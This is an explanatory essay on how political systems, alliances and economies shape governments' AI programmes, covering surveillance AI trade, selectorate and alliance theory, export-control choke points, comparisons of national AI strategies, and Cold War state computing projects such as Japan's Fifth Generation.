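# How political systems and alliances shape what governments want from AI and how they use it

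## What a state AI programme is and why governments' programmes differ

A state AI programme is a government's organised effort to fund, buy, steer or build artificial intelligence (AI), whether its own agencies or private firms do the work. Programmes differ a good deal in purpose. The Chinese government buys facial recognition partly to monitor its own population. The US Defense Department buys chatbots and planning software from commercial developers. British ministers describe their AI spending as a way to make the country safer, richer and less reliant on foreign technology. The usual explanations are a state's political system, its alliances, and its economy and firms.

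### The tools of a programme

Research grants pay scientists for work that anyone may later use. Britain's public research funder, UKRI, is supporting 20 "Turing AI Fellows" on subjects ranging from personalised medicine to nuclear safety. Through procurement, government agencies buy products under contract. On 2 December, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two contracts from a £180 million scheme. Arondite, a defence software company, will receive £3.1 million for a system that lets the armed forces swap one supplier's AI models for another's. Doubleword will receive £2 million to run AI models more cheaply on British machines. Both companies keep the intellectual property, so the government is supporting their development as well as buying from them.

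A state investment fund goes further and buys shares in firms. China has a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (more than $8 billion). On 19 October 2026 Wei Wei, an industry ministry official, said the fund had already backed a batch of good projects, but gave no names or amounts, according to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a tally of state funds' AI deals.

Governments also supply computing power and data. Public computing centres, such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, give researchers and small firms time on machines they could not afford. Saran (2026) reported in *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* that Britain's AI minister announced money in June to give open-source developers access to computing. Government agencies also hold camera footage, health files and tax records that no company could collect alone, and can give developers access to them. In *Exporting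 the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) count data from monitoring civilians among the advantages autocracies have in developing facial recognition.

Regulation sets what developers and users may do. In France, much of it comes from the European Union, and Tran's *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) notes that EU rules shape how the national programme runs. Regulation can also loosen restrictions. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes early work on a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised setting in which firms can try out AI for cyber defence. Export controls forbid the sale of a technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. The best-known example is the American licensing rules for advanced AI chips bound for China.

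Where a state AI programme ends is partly a matter of judgment. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes a technology sector that relies on state-backed money. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in October 2026, some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions invested alongside private technology groups, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. DeepSeek is still not a government laboratory, so it is sensible to count what the government does (the share purchase, the contract, the rule) and leave out the rest of the firm's business. Counting only government laboratories would leave the United States with hardly any programme, while counting everything domestic firms do would treat ordinary sales, such as chatbot subscriptions in California, as American state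 policy.

### Goals and uses

A programme's goals are its official purposes, and its uses are what agencies do with the results. The two can differ, as with "safe city" systems, which are networks of street cameras with software that recognises faces and vehicles. Governments say they buy these systems to fight crime. But in Uganda and Zambia, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Beraja and colleagues, technicians from Huawei, a Chinese company that sells such systems, helped the authorities spy on political opponents. Huawei denied this.

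A government's goals for AI are easy to find because ministers publish them, but how it uses AI is harder to find out, even in a country with a free press. In July 2025 the US Defense Department made deals with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI for the broad stated purpose of developing AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The department disclosed some of what followed, announcing on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini in its internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). But the contract records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) came out only because the news outlet The Intercept sued for them.

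Tran, who reviewed 72 works on national control over AI, is similarly cautious about official documents. An announcement shows that an agency has a mandate, but an evaluation of its work is needed to show what followed. Without a published evaluation, the outcome remains uncertain. English-language evidence on how Chinese programmes work in practice is especially patchy, which can bias comparisons in either direction. A lawsuit can expose an American use of AI while its Chinese counterpart stays secret, or readers may assume the worst about China where evidence is missing.

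### Chips, compute and frontier models

A modern AI model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text, images or other data through it and adjusting the weights until its output improves. This takes specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. Developers need the processing power of these chips, called compute, to train a model, and they need more of it whenever somebody uses the model. The Cabinet Office describes the cost of running models for users as a growing share of the total.

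A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In December 2026 the strongest come from a few American firms, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind, and many of them release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone with enough chips can run a copy. One of these, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot, climbed the global rankings of open models in the summer of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026). The leading American models mostly stay on servers that their developers control, so a foreign government that relies on them needs the company and the US government to keep allowing access. Even a model run domestically may need chips and software updates from abroad, as Tran points out. Governments that speak of "sovereign AI"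 want AI whose chips, models or data they can use without another state's permission, though they differ on how much of this the term covers.

Several developers in both countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at such work. A government does not necessarily share the goals of its country's companies.

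### How political scientists measure regime type

Regime type is how a country's rulers gain and lose power, placed on a scale from autocracy through weak democracy to strong democracy. Two data sets dominate work on the subject. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based in Gothenburg, combines the judgments of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers the quality of elections, the freedoms that elections need, and the checks that courts and parliaments place on the executive. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, also use V-Dem data to sort countries into four classes:

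- In a closed autocracy, voters have no multiparty election for the executive.
- In an electoral autocracy, they have one, but the vote or the freedoms around it fall well short.
- In an electoral democracy, the elections are free and fair.
- In a liberal democracy, courts and parliament also constrain the government, and the law protects civil liberties.

The older Polity scale runs from -10, a hereditary monarchy, to +10, a consolidated democracy. Its six components cover how leaders reach office, what limits their authority and how open political competition is. The Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project* suggests three bands: autocracies from -10 to -6, "anocracies", which mix features of autocracy and democracy, from -5 to +5, and democracies from +6 to +10.

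"Weak democracy" has no fixed range on either scale, and each study sets its own cutoff. Beraja and colleagues group all countries with a Polity score below 6 as "autocracies and weak democracies" and compare them with "mature democracies", which score 7 or more. Most of their weak democracies therefore fall into Polity's anocracy category. Findings about the group also cannot be attributed to autocracies alone, since a country with contested elections and a score of 5 counts the same as an absolute monarchy.

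The two scales currently disagree about the United States. The Center for Systemic Peace scores it 0 from 20 January 2025, at the "cusp of autocracy", because its coders judge that the president's authority has become unlimited. Nord and colleagues also record a steep fall, with their score for constraints from Congress dropping by a third in one year. But they find American elections largely unaffected, and class the country as an electoral democracy that might still qualify as a liberal one. The United States would therefore count among the weak democracies and autocracies on the first scale and among the democracies on the second. Classifications near the thresholds are often uncertain, so V-Dem gives a range of 74 to 95 democracies worldwide, with a best estimate of 87.

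### What an alliance commits its members to

Political scientists use the word "ally" more narrowly than most people, who apply it to any friendly country. Brett Ashley Leeds of Rice University, writing for Good Authority, defines an alliance as a written legal agreement in which one country promises to assist another in a military conflict. The alliance data set Leeds maintains has separate codes for promises to defend a partner, to stay neutral, to refrain from attack and to consult, according to the QoG Institute's variable list. A defence pact is the strongest kind of alliance. As of August 2024 the United States had one with most of Europe through NATO, with most of Latin America, and with Japan, South Korea, Australia and a few others. It had none with Israel, Saudi Arabia or Taiwan, which are allies only in the everyday sense.

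Even a defence pact leaves its members considerable freedom to decide how to respond to an attack. Under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, and each must take "such action as it deems necessary". NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* (2025) traces the phrase to the negotiations of the late 1940s, when the European governments wanted an automatic American military response and the Americans would not promise one.

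None of this obliges a member to buy an ally's AI, share its own or adopt the same aims. Kinne (2025) reports in *Five Questions on Defense Cooperation Agreements* that only 10 to 15 per cent of existing alliances require any peacetime activity. Arms sales, exercises and joint research on military technology more often rest on separate defence cooperation agreements, which states also sign with countries they have never promised to defend. If alliances shape AI programmes, they probably do so indirectly. Forces that train together need compatible equipment, and Leeds notes in Good Authority that weaker states often make economic or diplomatic concessions to a stronger ally in return for protection.

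### Why comparing China with the United States is not enough

Suppose the Chinese government spends more on facial recognition than the American government does. An autocracy's fear of its own citizens would explain the difference. China's size would also explain it, because a home market of 1.4 billion people lets camera makers spread their costs. Rivalry with the United States would too, because it gives China a reason to build up any technology that a rival might cut off. Since all three explanations fit China, comparing it with the United States alone can't show how much each one matters.

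More cases would help, but there are few large programmes. More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed it with dedicated spending on sovereign compute, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). The strategies are mostly evidence about governments' goals.

One approach is to compare pairs of countries that share most features but differ in the one being studied. The table sorts some candidate countries by their regime class for 2025, as assigned by Nord and colleagues, and by whether they had a defence pact with the United States as of August 2024.

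| Regime type | Defence pact with the United States | No such pact |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Germany, Japan, South Korea | Taiwan |
| Electoral democracy | United Kingdom | Israel |
| Electoral autocracy | Hungary, Türkiye | India, Russia |
| Closed autocracy | None in this selection | China, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |

Germany and Hungary are both in NATO and the European Union but have different regime types. Japan and Taiwan are both liberal democracies, but only Japan has a defence pact with the United States. These pairs also differ in other ways. Germany's economy is many times the size of Hungary's, and Taiwan makes the chips that other countries need. The gap in the bottom row is another limitation, because none of these countries is a closed autocracy under formal American protection.

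Statistics covering many countries can provide better evidence when a product is common enough. Beraja and colleagues collected 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Strong democracies had an average of 18.2 import deals each, compared with 8.5 for weak democracies and autocracies. But rich democracies import more advanced technology of every kind, so the economists used trade in other frontier technologies, such as robots and genomic products, as a control. They tested whether a pair of countries was more likely to trade surveillance AI than its trade in those goods would suggest. They also tested whether purchases rose in years of political unrest. If governments buy the cameras to hold on to power, this rise should appear in weak democracies and autocracies but not in mature democracies, and for surveillance AI but not for robots. A country's wealth or general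 preference for Chinese goods could hardly produce that whole pattern. The method counts deals, mostly from company announcements and news reports, so it does not show what the police did with the cameras. It also cannot be applied to frontier models, because only a few countries produce them.

Following one country through time holds its size and geography fixed. The American fall on both democracy scales in 2025 is still hard to use as a test of regime type, because a new administration also brought new trade and defence policies, and AI improved enormously in the same months. Older programmes combine features differently. The Soviet Union, like China, was an autocracy and a rival of the United States, but it had no commercial technology sector comparable to China's. Archives on older programmes have also opened, and their minutes, budgets and contracts can show which argument persuaded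 the officials who made a decision. Outsiders see very few such documents from programmes that are still running, above all in China.

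## Three explanations of what governments want from AI

Most arguments about national AI programmes draw on older theories of why governments act as they do. Some writers start from how rulers stay in power, others from foreign threats and the allies who help against them, and others from what a country's firms can make and what the technology is good for. A government can worry about its citizens, its neighbours and its growth rate at the same time, so these writers disagree about which concern determines how it spends its money.

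### The political system

Selectorate theory is the most exact version of the political explanation. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office, and then asks whose support they need. The selectorate is everybody who has some chance of a say in who rules. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. After Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult had a vote, so the selectorate was very large, but the winning coalition was only the Republican Guard and Saddam's own clan. An American president needs the support of tens of millions of voters.

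Rulers can reward their supporters with private goods, such as contracts, bribes and protection from the law, or with public goods that everyone enjoys, such as health care, property rights and national security. A ruler with a billion dollars to spend could give 1,000 supporters a million dollars each, which would be worth more to them than any hospital. If the ruler needs the support of 30 million voters, the same money comes to about $33 each, and hospitals are the better way to win them over. Small coalitions are also more loyal, because their members know that a challenger could replace them from the rest of the selectorate and that anyone who defects will probably lose everything. A defector in a democracy has less to lose and a roughly even chance of ending up in the next coalition.

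Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, add the people outside the coalition, who may rebel. The government in their model has to keep within a budget:

*R* + *N* · *t* · *f*(*g*) ≥ *p* · *g* + *W* · *z*

The left side is revenue. *R* is revenue that requires no work by citizens, such as oil income or foreign aid. The rest is tax at rate *t* on what *N* residents produce, and their output *f*(*g*) rises with the quantity of public goods, *g*. The right side is spending on public goods at price *p*, plus private goods *z* for each of the *W* members of the coalition. The leader keeps what is left. But some public goods, especially free assembly and a free press, also help people to organise, so the probability that a rebellion succeeds, ρ(*g*), also rises with *g*.

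An autocrat who bans meetings and closes newspapers makes a revolt less likely to succeed, but also makes people less productive, so tax revenue falls. A ruler with oil can bear that loss more easily than one who depends on taxes. The results of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's statistical tests fit the model. Under revolutionary pressure, governments with plenty of unearned revenue cut public goods and tended to become more authoritarian, while governments without it provided more public goods and democratised.

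They were writing about revolutions in general, but surveillance AI fits easily into their model. Police who can pick the organisers out of a crowd make a revolt less likely to succeed, and the ruler can leave the phone network running for everyone else. In the model's terms, ρ falls while *g* stays where it is. The cameras should therefore be worth most to a ruler who faces revolt and depends on taxes, because for that ruler the older methods of repression are expensive. An oil monarchy can afford the older methods and the cameras as well. A democratic leader is much more likely to lose office in an election than in a revolt, and has less use for either. (Police demand may also improve the domestic AI industry, as the economists who wrote *AI-tocracy* argue.)

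Courts, newspapers and private firms widen the difference. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect many of these institutions to result from a large coalition, but don't include them in its definition. Where these institutions exist, a police force that tracks opposition politicians risks a lawsuit and a scandal. A software company can also turn the police down and sell to banks instead.

Democracies may also want AI for their armies. Selectorate theorists count national security as a public good, so a leader with a large coalition has good reason to pay for it. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, describes autocracies such as China, Russia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as integrating AI with military and surveillance capabilities. Selectorate theory supports the surveillance part of that description, but the military part applies equally well to the Pentagon.

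Measurement is also a problem, because studies of AI usually classify countries by regime type, whereas selectorate theory is about the size of the coalition. The two measures nearly match for extreme democracies and extreme autocracies, but their correlation is only 0.63 for the countries in between. Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew scored 0.75 for coalition size and 0.40 for democracy. India generally scored between 0.90 and 0.95 for democracy but only 0.75 for coalition size, because in many constituencies politicians need to satisfy only a local patron who can deliver a bloc of votes. Selectorate theorists would therefore expect more public-spirited uses of AI in a state like Lee's Singapore than its democracy score suggests, and more patronage in India. A study that used only the democracy score could count either result as evidence against the theory.

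### Can AI tell an autocrat the truth?

An autocrat who silences critics also loses a source of information. Democratic leaders can judge roughly whether a policy is working from votes, newspapers and protests. Autocrats have relied on petitions, secret opinion surveys, domestic intelligence and statistics. Machine learning appears to solve this problem, since autocrats could use it to estimate what people think without letting them say it in public. If it worked, autocrats would have a second reason to want AI.

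*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI will often make the problem worse because of where its training data come from. Suppose a security service trains a model on arrest records to find likely dissidents. The model learns whom the police already suspected, so the police watch those groups more closely and make more arrests. When those arrests are added to the records, they seem to confirm the model. American police forces can fall into the same loop, but there the people targeted can protest with some chance of success. In an autocracy, officials share the prejudice in the data, and nobody outside the government can safely point it out.

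Most of their Chinese examples involve officials reporting numbers to their superiors. Local officials manipulated growth figures because their promotions depended on growth. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, China built an online system for reporting diseases, but in late 2019 the authorities in Wuhan did not use it and punished a doctor who reported a SARS-like illness. During Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics. Better software would have done little to prevent any of this, because the officials responsible for entering the data had reasons to distort or withhold it.

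This is a serious objection to the idea that AI favours tyranny, but a weaker one to the claim that autocrats will buy more of it, because rulers who can't see the errors have no reason to stop buying. It also applies more to some products than to others. Software's estimates of public opinion can't be reliably checked in a country without free speech. When a camera matches a face to a police file, an officer can often check the match on the spot, even if the police had no good reason to open the file. Farrell and colleagues offer examples and a mechanism, but no measurements comparing regimes that use more machine learning with regimes that use less. They also expect the damage to come in the long run, so a few years of stability in China would not refute them.

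### Threats and alliances

Snyder's classic work on alliances, *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), treats states as rational actors and sets domestic politics aside in a footnote to keep the theory simple. In another footnote, Snyder argues that Western Europe would have sided with the United States even without cultural or ideological affinity, because its security required it. Applied to AI, this reasoning suggests that a government would try to build or buy whatever its rivals have that its allies will not supply, whether or not it faces elections.

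Snyder argues that allies fear both abandonment, where an ally does not help when it matters, and entrapment, where an ally drags them into a war over something they don't care about. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other. A firm promise reassures an ally, but it may also make that ally more reckless, and it gives up the leverage that comes from keeping the ally guessing. The difficulty of the choice depends on how much each ally needs the other. European members of NATO depended on American forces for their own defence, while the United States depended on Europe only indirectly, through its interest in containing Soviet power.

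Chips and models could work like military promises. An American government that can withdraw them at any time has leverage over its allies, but it also gives those allies a reason to build their own. Fear of abandonment can lead to opposite policies, which makes an ally's choice hard to predict. A nervous ally may buy American systems to tie itself more closely to its protector, or pay for domestic ones in case the protector leaves. Snyder argues that the dilemma is milder in a world with two great powers, where allies have nowhere else to go, and he thinks this is why NATO members could safely quarrel so much. If only the United States and China can supply the best AI, American allies may keep buying American systems even as they complain.

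In 1991, James Morrow, who later helped develop selectorate theory, described unequal alliances as a trade of security for autonomy. Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* defines security as a state's ability to preserve the arrangements it likes, and autonomy as its freedom to pursue changes it wants. The stronger ally supplies security, and the weaker one gives up autonomy in return, for example by providing military bases or granting its protector some control over its policies. Morrow, who tested the model on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965, expected unequal alliances to last longer than alliances of equals because a change in the weaker state's strength doesn't upset the bargain. A base, for example, is useful to the protector whether the host's army grows or shrinks.

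A state could give up some control over its AI in exchange for American protection, for example by promising to follow American export controls or to run government work on American cloud services. If this explanation is right, states under American protection will give up more control than other states, and will ask for some of it back as they grow stronger.

Morrow's model implies that an ally will demand more autonomy as it grows stronger, but Japan fits this poorly. Its military spending has risen since the 1960s, apart from the 2000s, and successive agreements have widened what its forces do alongside the Americans. Yet the area of the American bases in Japan hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and Japan's payments towards the cost of the American presence generally rose. One reason, Miyaoka suggests, is that the bases also protect Japan, because an attack on the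 country would involve American troops from the start. Hosting them may therefore be part of Japan's protection, even though it looks like a concession. An American data centre on allied soil might similarly help protect its host, so it is risky to count every purchase of American AI as a loss of autonomy.

### Choke points

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks, like alliances, can give one country power over another. Banks, internet firms and manufacturers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so a few hubs carry much of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

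Farrell and Newman's best-known case is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions, after American pressure. Both uses depended on SWIFT's position as a hub and on laws and agencies that could make a private company comply. In *Nature* in May 2022, Farrell and Newman used the sanctions on Russia to argue that weak links in finance and supply chains are easy to turn into weapons.

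Nvidia and TSMC are hubs of this kind for AI, and the American government can reach both through its export rules. Export control is an explicit aim of its July 2025 AI policy. *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, interprets that policy as a plan to use AI for economic and geopolitical leverage, with "trusted networks" of like-minded allies in place of wider cooperation.

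If protection matters most, as Morrow's theory implies, a treaty ally of the United States need not worry about buying American chips. On Farrell and Newman's theory, control of the hub matters more, so the ally is exposed too, because the American government could use the same licensing rules in a trade dispute with an ally. Each time a government uses a choke point, others also learn to look for a way around it. A state may then fund a domestic chip or model that is worse and more expensive than the American one, simply because nobody abroad can cut off access to it.

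Explanations based on threat are hard to test because governments have a lot of say in what counts as a threat. A minister who wants an AI programme to support jobs or to watch the opposition can usually find a foreign danger that justifies it. A better test is whether countries in the same strategic position behave alike. If alliances matter more than regime type, for example, Germany and Hungary should buy similar systems.

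### The economy, firms and the technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more power from adopting AI widely than from building the best model. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving for a long time and are useful in most industries, but bring their full benefits only after firms have reorganised around them. Ding disputes the usual view that power goes to the country that invents such a technology and dominates the new industry. He argues that inventions cross borders fairly easily, while adoption across a whole economy takes decades and depends on a large supply of ordinary engineers who can fit the technology to a particular factory or hospital.

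He tests this on three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because it spread mechanical skills widely, even though other countries had distinguished scientists. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 by spreading machine-made, interchangeable parts through its industries, although Germany led in chemicals. In the late twentieth century Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but computing spread further through the American economy. A government that accepts the argument would spend less on producing one outstanding model and more on technical colleges, common standards and small firms that have never used AI.

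Ding's theory is about which countries gain power, not what governments want. It explains government programmes only if officials come to share his view or competition pushes them towards the same policy anyway. It also depends on AI resembling electricity in the relevant ways. If AI systems can do much of the engineers' work of adapting AI to each business, a shortage of engineers will matter less, and the country with the best models may keep more of the advantage.

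Firms also limit what a government can choose. A state with strong private developers can leave much of the work to them under contracts and rules, but a state without them has to organise more of it centrally. *Destined for Balance* (Sun and Chen, 2025) examined this in the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia using fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis. This method scores how far each country belongs to groups such as "high income" and then identifies combinations of features that go with an outcome, in this case how centralised the country's governance of AI is. High-income states tended to decentralise if their AI research was strong and to centralise if it was weak. Income and research strength both mattered more than the level of ethical risk.

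This gives some support to an economic explanation, but rather less than it seems to. Sun and Chen did not include regime type among their three factors, so they could not show that income and research matter more than politics. Three factors that can each be high or low give eight combinations, as many as there were countries in the study. The measures also overlap. A country's number of open AI models counts towards its score for decentralisation, and its number of AI systems counts towards its research score, so a country that builds a lot of AI will tend to score high on both.

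### What the strategy texts have in common

If economics and technology determine what governments want from AI, national programmes should grow more alike. Researchers have mostly looked for this convergence in published AI strategies, which are numerous and easy to obtain.

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, found 95 countries with an AI strategy and coded the 74 national documents they could get in English, including some updated versions. For each document, they recorded whether it contained a given goal, method or principle. Several appear in most of the documents: support for national research in 71, ethical use of AI in 68, building national capacity in 61 and becoming a leader in AI in 59. Human rights appear as a goal in only 23 and national security in 15.

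Researchers compared what 31 AI strategies from 2017 to 2021 emphasised. They first read the texts and listed 13 functions of government, which they grouped under "development", "control" and "promotion". Control here means the state's control over AI through ethics, regulation, data policy and national security, not control of the population. They then ran a topic model, a program that finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents and estimates how much of each document belongs to each set. They averaged the results of the two methods. Lithuania's averages were 27 per cent development, 34.5 per cent control and 37.5 per cent promotion, so they classed it under promotion.

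China and Russia were in the development group with Japan and South Korea. Most of the control group were EU members. The promotion group included the United States and Britain, but also India, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Sorting countries by regime type or by alliance with the United States would not produce these groups.

In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers reached a similar conclusion using newer documents. They scored the latest flagship strategy of each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then used a clustering program to group countries with similar scores. Germany and France shared a cluster with Saudi Arabia, Canada and South Korea. China's cluster included India, Japan, Estonia and Singapore, and the American cluster included Britain, Brazil and Bangladesh. They conclude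 that the familiar division into American, European and Chinese models is a poor guide to what a strategy emphasises.

The groups in both analyses cut across political systems, but their membership differs considerably. Saudi Arabia is with the United States in the older analysis and with Germany in the newer one. South Korea moves from China's group to Germany's, and India from America's to China's. Some governments may have changed their minds between documents. The groups also depend on what the researchers chose to measure and which document they used for each country. Antoine and Chalmers used the American AI Action Plan of 2025, and say that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have placed the United States elsewhere. The odd pairings are therefore good evidence against tidy blocs, but they give little reason to think that Germany and Saudi Arabia share particular aims.

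### Why similar texts need not mean similar uses

Governments write their AI strategies partly for investors and other governments, and few would announce in one that they plan to track dissidents. None of Antoine and Chalmers's eight themes covers policing or defence, so their method could group together two countries that differ greatly in how much they surveil people. Faveri and Bhasin did look for national security but rarely found it, and they suspect that governments cover it in separate documents. Canada, for instance, discusses military AI in its defence industrial strategy. The strategies are therefore least informative about surveillance and war, where the largest differences should appear if the political explanation is right.

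The same policy term can also describe different arrangements in different countries. *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence* (Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster, 2022) compared the policies of 22 countries and the European Union. Russia's strategy favoured self-regulation, which in most countries would mean that private firms set their own standards. But large state-owned companies had taken part in Russian self-regulation and had a big role in making the strategy, so the policy may have suited them. The paper also found that the attention a government gave to public responsibility was largely independent of the policy tools it chose, so a promise of responsible AI is a poor guide to whether the government will regulate, invest or leave things to the market.

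Some of the similarity probably comes from copying. Canada, China and Finland published the first strategies in 2017, and later governments could draw on them. Among the regions that Faveri and Bhasin studied, African countries stayed closest to their regional strategy. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI specialists drew heavily on the African Union's document. A ministry may well believe in a template it adapts, but the wording is weak evidence of what the ministry will buy. The evidence is weaker still because the coding records only whether each item is present, so a passing sentence about ethics counts as much as a funded regulator.

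The strategies show that governments of every type now say they want research, skills and growth from AI. This fits the economic explanation better than the other two. But an autocrat can want both growth and surveillance, and purchases, military rules and construction projects are better evidence than the strategies of how much each matters.

### What each explanation predicts

Almost none of these authors made predictions about AI on every point below, so the table extends their reasoning. The political explanation's predictions are least clear for the armed forces. Autocrats who distrust their generals may prefer machines because machines can't mutiny, or they may insist on making every decision themselves. The table assumes that the absence of independent courts and a free press matters more than either reaction. All three explanations predict that China will build its own models, so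 Japan, India and the Gulf monarchies are more useful for comparing the explanations on who builds models.

| Point in dispute | Political system | Threats and alliances | Economy, firms and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds surveillance AI | Mainly autocracies, where the police are large customers and share their data | States that fear relying on a rival's equipment, whatever their regime | Countries with strong electronics and software industries, including democracies |
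| Who buys it, and from whom | Autocracies and weak democracies, especially after unrest, from sellers who set few conditions | States buy from their protector or its allies and avoid its rivals | Any government that can afford it, from the supplier with the best price and quality |
| How far armed forces delegate decisions to AI | Further in autocracies, because courts, parliaments and the press restrain democracies | Furthest where the threat is greatest, with allies adopting similar practices | As far as the available systems work and save money, so forces with similar technology delegate to a similar degree |
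| Who builds its own models | Autocracies, to control what the models tell citizens | States without a protector, and allies that fear losing access | Countries with enough capital, chips and engineers, while the rest adapt foreign models |
| Whether rivals seek the same thing | No: autocracies put political control first, and democracies put public goods first | Yes: each wants military advantage and independence from the other | Largely yes: each wants growth, with differences that follow its industries |

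## What the state computing programmes of the Cold War show

Governments ran large computing programmes well before the present AI boom, and most have ended, so historians can compare what officials promised with what engineers built. Japan, the United States and Britain each started one between 1982 and 1984. All three were democracies, Japan and Britain had defence pacts with the United States, and their engineers read much the same research. China and India followed within a few years. The French and Soviet programmes date from the 1960s and used older machines, so they are easier to compare with each other than with the rest.

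| Programme | Start | Political system | Relation to the United States | Who led it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAS network, Soviet Union | Early 1960s (proposal) | One-party state | Adversary under embargo | Scientists in Kyiv, without a ministry of their own |
| Plan Calcul, France | 1966 | Democracy | Ally, but denied some machines | A government office for computing |
| Unified System, Soviet bloc | Late 1960s | One-party states | Adversaries under embargo | Soviet industrial ministries |
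| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982 | Democracy | Ally | Trade ministry |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983 | Democracy | – | Pentagon research agency |
| Alvey Programme, Britain | 1984 | Democracy | Ally | Trade and defence ministries, research council |
| 863 Programme, China | 1986 | One-party state | No alliance, under a looser embargo | State science commissions |
| PARAM, India | 1988 | Democracy | No alliance, denied a supercomputer | Electronics department |

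None of these programmes was meant for watching citizens, so we can't use them to test the political explanation on surveillance, where it is strongest. They are more useful for studying which states insist on building their own technology and whether rivals want the same things from it.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

By the late 1970s Japanese computers were about as good as foreign ones, and officials at the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had to decide what to do next. Their committee and its subgroups met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981, and the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project began in 1982. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) relays an account by Koichi Furukawa of Keio University, who describes a shift from catching up with other countries to doing risky original research that they could use too.

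Its engineers chose logic programming. In most programming languages, the programmer lists the steps for the computer to carry out. In a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer supplies facts and rules, and the computer looks for conclusions that follow from them. Given a rule defining grandmothers and the facts that Ana is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, it can work out that Ana is Carla's grandmother. The committee wanted a prototype with about 1,000 processors working in parallel, which together would make between 100 million and 1 billion such inferences a second.

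Prolog proved hard to run in parallel because it tries one rule and, if that leads nowhere, goes back and tries another. The engineers replaced it with a language in which the computer commits to the first rule whose opening test succeeds, a change that *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) calls a "language shift". This let many processors share the work, but programmers lost the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for AI.

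MITI paid for the whole Fifth Generation project, about 54 billion yen over 11 years, or $416.54 million according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). A new research centre in Tokyo, ICOT, did the work with young engineers on loan from the computer companies that built the machines. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) describes a theorem-proving program that ran faster almost in proportion to the number of processors and settled some open problems in algebra. Another program predicted the possible judgments in a criminal case. One outside assessor, in the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, put the hardware's speed at 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range, and ranked ICOT's work "on par with the best in the world".

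Hardly anybody could use it, though, because the main software ran only on ICOT's own machines. Meanwhile, ordinary processors were improving quickly. By late 1993 a version of the same language made 3.7 million inferences a second on a computer from the American company DEC, so 27 of those computers would in theory have matched the 100 million inferences a second. A high-level committee organised by MITI praised the science but concluded that companies could not bring the results to market within a few years. The budget fell from 7.2 billion yen in fiscal 1991 to 1.3 billion in 1993, and ICOT gave its software away before closing in 1995.

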